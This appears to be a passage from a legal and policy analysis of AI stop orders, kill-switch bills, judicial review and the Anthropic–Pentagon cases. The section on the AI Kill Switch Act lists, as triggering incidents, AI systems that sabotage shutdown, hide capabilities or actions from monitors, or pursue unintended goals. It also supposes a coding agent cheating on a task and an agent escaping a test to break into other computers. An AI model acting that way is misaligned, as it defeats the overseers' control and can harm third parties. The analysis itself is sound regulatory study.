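| Rule | Cost if the model is dangerous | Cost if the alarm is false |
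|---|---|---|
| Officials stop the model for 45 days before a court can act | None | $900 million |
| The model stays available until a judge rules | $1 billion | None |
| Officials stop the model, but the order lapses after 10 days unless a judge upholds it | None | $200 million |

With these invented numbers, the 45-day rule beats the judge-first rule only if officials are right in at least 47% of cases. The third rule is never worse than the 45-day rule, and it beats the judge-first rule if more than one alarm in six is genuine. Real judges make mistakes, and they might act within a day in a true emergency, which would make a judge-first rule much less dangerous. Even so, the example strongly supports letting officials act immediately and bringing in a court soon afterwards.

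Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggested an almost identical emergency power in June, but press accounts of the October draft don't mention one. The framework also required only a "significant" risk of catastrophic harm, while the draft reportedly requires an imminent one.

The draft would also override some state laws. In June, Anthropic had argued that states should keep their full authority unless Congress enacted a strong federal law. Anthropic can fairly say that a power to block releases goes further than anything in California's law. Critics could answer that the federal law would still be too weak to justify overriding state laws, because officials would have to win a lawsuit before they could stop an imminent disaster.

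Anthropic has an interest in these rules because they would bind it and because it was the only developer whose models the government had forced off the market. That may explain why the company now prefers to have a judge decide rather than the Commerce Secretary, but it does not make the proposal wrong.

### Acting after an incident

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, says this power would apply to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

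The text is narrower in one way and much broader in another. According to the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred. Outside testing, any of these would count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
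- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

The Secretary could order a company to stop a model only after an incident. A company's discovery in testing that its model could help a terrorist would not be enough. On the known facts, the reported jailbreak of Fable 5 would not have qualified either.

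But three of the four incidents require no injury or damage. Under a literal reading, a coding agent that cheated on a task could have pursued an unintended goal, and the Secretary could then order a response. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should rule out shutting down a popular service because one agent cheated. It is unclear how the exception for testing would apply to an agent that escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers.

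A company could ask the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order at any time in the first 60 days, which is much quicker access to a court than under the FRONTIER Act. But the order would have no expiry date, and the bill does not require the Secretary to state what would end it. Breaking the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

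The definition of a covered company has a possible loophole. A company qualifies only if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, the law would not apply to a new model until the year after its release, and perhaps later. The Secretary would have to update the definition by rule and could probably close the loophole that way.

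### The Senate's unpublished draft

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated a third approach but had not released its text when Semafor described the talks in September. Cruz wrote that he was working on legislation about catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts.

Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable" precautions under the draft, according to its report carried by Business Standard. The negotiators had not settled the role of federal courts. It matters a great deal whether the government would have to go to court before stopping a model, much as in Anthropic's draft, or the company would have to sue afterwards, much as in the FRONTIER Act.

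The talks may also have stalled on this point. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close* relays a report from Punchbowl, a political news outlet, that disagreements with Anthropic had put a deal on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted developers to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power". The phrase could mean an order with no end date or a permanent power to seek orders. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit would address an objection to the first but not to the second.

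| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model? | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The Homeland Security Secretary |
| What must they find? | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of similar size, from three sources | An incident that has already occurred |
| When can a court consider the evidence? | After a final order, up to 45 days after the model stops | Before the model stops | As soon as the company files a petition |
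| How long can an order last? | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Not reported | No limit |
| Are other federal routes closed? | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risks | Yes, for other agencies | No |

### After the November elections

None of these proposals has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the House has also referred it to the Science Committee. In August, Rep. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the end of the year (Rep. Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), but that now looks very unlikely. Anthropic's proposal was still an early, private draft on 5 November (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

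Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. It also cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. But Democratic leaders have not settled how to organise the work, and some incoming committee chairs oppose a special AI committee because it would take over part of their jurisdiction.

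Some Democrats and their allies want to go further than a stop order. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on superintelligence. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary that defines superintelligence partly as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance". Under such a ban, Congress would make the main decision in advance, but someone would still have to decide whether a particular model met the definition.

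President Trump remains the largest obstacle. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes him as hostile to anything that could hinder the industry. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. The FRONTIER Act has Republican sponsors, but signing it would mean giving up powers that his administration used in June. The AI Kill Switch Act would add a power without taking any away, so he might sign it more readily.

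## How courts review a refusal or a stop order

A US court normally reviews an agency's refusal or stop order under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, much as a supervisory regulator reviews a developer's decision. The judge asks whether officials had the legal power to act, followed the required procedure, considered the evidence and gave reasons that support the result, but does not decide independently whether the model is safe.

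A legislature can instead provide for an appeal on the merits, in which a judge or specialist tribunal hears the evidence and makes the decision again. It can also bar officials from acting until they have persuaded a judge, as in the bill Anthropic drafted in October.

Suppose the law allows a model's safeguards to fail at most once in 1,000 attacks. The developer estimates 0.7 failures per 1,000, while officials, who used harsher attacks, estimate 1.3. The judge thinks 0.9 is the most likely figure, but accepts that a competent expert could have used the officials' method.

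| Arrangement | What the judge asks | Who wins in the example? | Before the judge rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential review | Was the officials' conclusion reasonable? | The agency | The refusal or order normally stands |
| Appeal on the merits | Does the model meet the limit? | The developer | The refusal or order normally stands |
| Judge-first order | Have officials proved that the model exceeds the limit? | The developer | The model stays available |

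An appeal on the merits protects a developer from a biased or careless agency, but it also lets a judge with no training in machine learning choose between two sets of experts, and the developer can usually afford the better-paid ones. Requiring officials to get a judge's approval before they act helps the developer mainly by putting the burden of delay on officials. This protects the developer less if the judge only has to find that officials have plausible evidence, as when police ask for a search warrant. A legislature therefore has to decide both when a judge should review the agency's decision and how closely.

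A developer that wins under deferential review may still be unable to release its model. The court usually sends the application back to the regulator, which can refuse it again with better reasons.

### The refused vaping products

In 2025 the Supreme Court applied the deferential test to officials' decision to keep a product off the market. Under a 2009 law, the FDA must refuse permission to sell a new tobacco product unless the company shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Officials consider how many smokers might quit and how many other people, especially the young, might start.

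More than 500 companies applied to sell a total of 6.5 million vaping products, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025), and the FDA refused essentially all the flavoured ones. Two of the companies sued. Their products included a liquid called "Jimmy the Juice Peachy Strawberry". They argued that the FDA had told applicants what to submit and then judged them on something else. Hall, in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C*, sets out their four complaints:

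- The FDA had suggested that companies would not need long or randomised studies, then faulted them for not having any.
- It had let companies choose which products to compare theirs with, then demanded a comparison with tobacco-flavoured ones.
- It had said it would concentrate its enforcement on certain devices, then refused dessert, fruit and candy flavours for every device.
- It had called companies' plans for keeping the products away from young people "critical", then did not consider them.

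The Fifth Circuit agreed and called this a "surprise switcheroo". The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling. As Howe explains in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that judges may not "substitute their own judgment for that of the agency". An agency can change its position if it shows it knows it is doing so, gives good reasons and considers whether people have seriously relied on the old position. The new policy does not have to be better than the old one.

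On the first three complaints, the Court found that the FDA had not changed its position. The agency's guidance contained so many caveats that it had never made what Wiggin and Dana quote as a "hard-and-fast commitment". Alito described an agency "feeling its way toward a final stance". Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought that description was unfair because, in her view, the FDA had reasonably let companies choose how to prove their case.

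This gives officials a reason to be vague. Suppose an AI authority's guidance says that 1,000 simulated attacks "may be sufficient". A developer spends three months running them, and the authority then refuses the model because it wants 10,000. A court would probably uphold the refusal. If the guidance had said "will be sufficient", officials would have had to admit the change, justify it and consider the three months the developer had spent. A legislature could protect developers better by requiring the authority to publish binding test requirements and to judge each application by those in force when the developer filed it.

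The Court also said that the tobacco law lets the FDA decide what counts as valid scientific evidence. Hall expects this to help the agency in disputes over drugs and medical devices, because the laws governing those products use similar language. It would probably help an AI authority too, unless Congress specified which tests were good enough.

On the fourth complaint, the FDA conceded that it had changed its position. It had skipped the marketing plans for "efficiency", according to Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, but argued that this made no difference because it had read similar plans from other companies and still refused their applications. The Fifth Circuit had thought that a court must return a case to the agency after such an error unless the law required the refusal. The Supreme Court considered that rule too strict and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider,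 but did not say how much an error has to matter.

That open question would matter a great deal for AI, because an official in a hurry might overlook one of a developer's safeguards. If the agency then only has to tell the court that it would have refused the model anyway, it will nearly always say so. The Court also did not decide whether the FDA should have set its requirements through a formal rule, or whether the statute was unconstitutionally vague.

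Even a deferential court requires a regulator to give reasons. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic contained none, and would probably have failed this test if Congress had not exempted export controls from it.

### Who decides what the statute means?

Judges defer much less to officials on what a law means than on what the evidence shows. Under the *Chevron* rule, which dates from 1984, federal courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves, although they may still find the agency's view persuasive.

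The Court added that Congress can give an agency discretion, sometimes by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then decide how far that discretion extends and whether officials used it sensibly.

This makes it hard to predict how a court will read a phrase like "unreasonable risk". Suppose officials refuse a very useful model because they read the phrase as covering any chance of disaster above 0.1%. The developer replies that a risk is unreasonable only if it outweighs the model's benefits. One judge could treat this as a question of meaning and side with the developer, even if the officials' reading was sensible, while another could treat "unreasonable" as flexible and leave the choice to the officials. It is just as hard to predict whether a court would read the phrase to cover misuse, or would consider a model less risky if attackers can already use a similar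 one.

One discouraging precedent concerns asbestos. A 1976 law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk". In 1989, after about ten years of work, the EPA banned most products containing asbestos. The Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban in 1991, partly because it thought the EPA had not properly compared the costs and benefits or considered less burdensome measures. Congress rewrote the law in 2016 so that officials do not consider cost when they determine whether a risk is unreasonable.

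An AI statute could avoid a similar dispute by stating whether benefits count and either setting the limit or expressly requiring the authority to set it. Most arguments in court would then be about the evidence, on which judges defer to the authority. A precise statute gives officials less freedom but makes their decisions easier to defend. Under a vague statute, a judge may rule years later that officials applied the wrong test, as Judge Pratt did when interpreting "safe" in the methadone case.

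Courts are stricter still when an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. Under the major questions doctrine, the agency must point to clear authorisation from Congress. In an early example, the FDA claimed power over cigarettes in 1996, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given it that power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the doctrine to reject an EPA plan to move electricity generation away from coal.

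*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis that favours approval before release, concludes that Congress would have to pass a new law to require it. A law that plainly required a licence for each frontier model should satisfy the doctrine. The legal risk is greater when officials stretch a narrower power. For example, a court might require clearer wording from Congress before letting officials use the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for safety frameworks to cap the risk of every release. Developers could make the same objection to export controls on chatbots, but Supreme Court justices have disagreed about whether the doctrine applies to foreign affairs and national security.

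### Does a licence restrain speech?

Even a clear statute must comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are bans that officials impose before publication. A developer could argue that a law forbidding a model's release without a licence is a prior restraint, because the model is made of code and produces text.

Mark and Scher assess First Amendment protection separately for training algorithms, model weights and outputs. The algorithms are probably protected because engineers write, read and discuss them. The weights are probably unprotected because nobody can read them and they instruct a machine rather than inform a person. The text a model produces probably counts as the speech of the person using it, and people also have a right to receive information.

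The closest precedent is Daniel Bernstein's challenge in the 1990s to a rule that required an export licence to publish an encryption program. The courts treated human-readable source code as speech, but Mark and Scher note that the decision does not bind other courts. No court has ruled on a licence for deploying a frontier model, since no US law requires one.

If the First Amendment does protect a model, a licence could still be lawful with four safeguards, which come partly from a 1965 case about film censorship:

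1. Clear standards for approval and refusal.
2. A prompt decision.
3. Access to a court.
4. A burden on the government to justify a refusal.

Mark and Scher think an approval regime can meet these conditions. That seems too optimistic about the last condition, because a licence modelled on drug approval puts the burden on the developer. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review would also be hard to reconcile with the third. A rule requiring the regulator to go to a judge first fits better, because the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court in the film case. A short emergency order that lapses unless a judge confirms it would probably fit too.

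The government's best reply is that a model is a functional product. Mark and Scher compare it to a skyscraper, which may express an architect's ideas but still needs fire exits. Courts have often upheld rules aimed at what software does rather than what it expresses. If a court sees a licensing law this way, the government needs to show only that the law substantially serves an important interest. The law would not need all four safeguards, but it would still have to give officials adequate standards.

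One weakness of the comparison is that a language model's main function is to produce language. A test of whether it will explain how to make a pathogen also identifies the forbidden answers by their subject. A court might therefore apply strict scrutiny, which requires the law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government could still win. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher expect courts to find biological weapons a more convincing danger than loss of control over AI, which some judges may consider too abstract.

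A regulator's argument that it is restricting a model's function, not its speech, is much stronger when it reviews whether the model can help someone build a weapon than when it reviews the model's opinions. A US authority that refused to approve a model because of political bias, as Chinese officials can, would probably lose in court.

### National security: two rulings about one company

In 2026, Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, in a dispute that involved both the First Amendment and judicial deference. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued designations under two laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. The cases concern government purchasing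 rather than a developer's freedom to release a model, but they show how judges treat officials who cite national security.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she accepted that the government was owed deference on national security and then examined its evidence. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The memorandum relied on a claim, later abandoned by the government, that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models after delivering them. Lin found that officials had really wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised them.

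She held that they had violated the First Amendment, had failed to give Anthropic notice and a hearing, and had exceeded their powers under the statute. She also found the designation arbitrary and capricious. Her order cancelled the designation and a directive that had forbidden military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated commercial business. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

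In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its fears. Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from performing some tasks for government users, and a dispute over an overseas military operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it.

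The judges disagreed mainly about the word "manipulate". The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to disrupt its use. The majority thought Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that its good intentions were irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress meant subversive or deceptive interference, not restrictions that a company openly announces, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Her reading seems to fit the surrounding words better, because they describe hostile acts. Under either reading, the meaning of the statute mattered at least as much as deference.

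The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority as explaining that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years, and that the Pentagon had still given the company part of a $200 million contract in July 2025. The Pentagon acted only when negotiations over the terms of use broke down.

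The two rulings are formally compatible because the law in the California case refers to an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers "any person". The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the judges treated similar facts differently. The government had told the Washington court that deference is "at its apex" for predictions about national security, as Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* reports. Anthropic answered that Hegseth had dropped his claim about access after delivery and now said he feared hidden restrictions added before delivery. Lin counted the abandoned claim against the government, while the Washington majority found the fear of restrictions reasonable.

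*Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* (Tuli, 2026) argues that courts must distinguish genuine security judgements from pretexts. Courts can do this more easily when officials have to record their reasons before they act. An explanation given afterwards may be sincere, but a judge has less evidence that it was the real reason.

In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the test, which covers the company's chance of winning, irreparable harm to it, harm to the government, and the public interest. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they weighed what MeriTalk quotes them as calling a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company"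 against interference with military purchasing during a conflict. The designation therefore stayed in force for more than five months before they ruled on whether it was lawful. A developer whose model is under a stop order could face a similar wait.

Such a developer would have a better argument than Anthropic had in Washington. A military customer has an obvious interest in choosing tools it trusts, and other customers could still buy Claude. An order to withdraw a model from everyone restricts the developer far more, and the government cannot defend it as a purchasing decision. But the majority wrote that it is for the President and the Secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Judges who defer to the executive on military risks may be just as reluctant to second-guess an official who warns of a cyberattack on power stations.

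The Washington ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

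### Review in the European Union

If the European Commission told a developer to restrict or withdraw a model under the AI Act, the developer would normally have about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Such a measure is a "request" under Article 93, but the court would probably review it because the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it. The developer could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

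EU judges also usually leave complex technical assessments to the Commission unless it has made a manifest error. They check that its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion, and that the measure is proportionate. In a 2002 case, the drug company Pfizer challenged an EU ban on adding an antibiotic to animal feed. Officials feared the antibiotic would make bacteria resistant to human medicines. The court upheld the ban, although the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk. It held that officials may act before they have full proof, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. The Commission could rely on that case if experts disagreed about a model, but it would still have to meet the conditions in Article 93.

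EU judges review fines more closely, and under the AI Act they can cancel, reduce or increase them. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend an order to withdraw a model. To have it suspended, the developer would have to show an arguable case and a risk of serious, irreparable harm, and EU judges rarely accept lost sales as irreparable.
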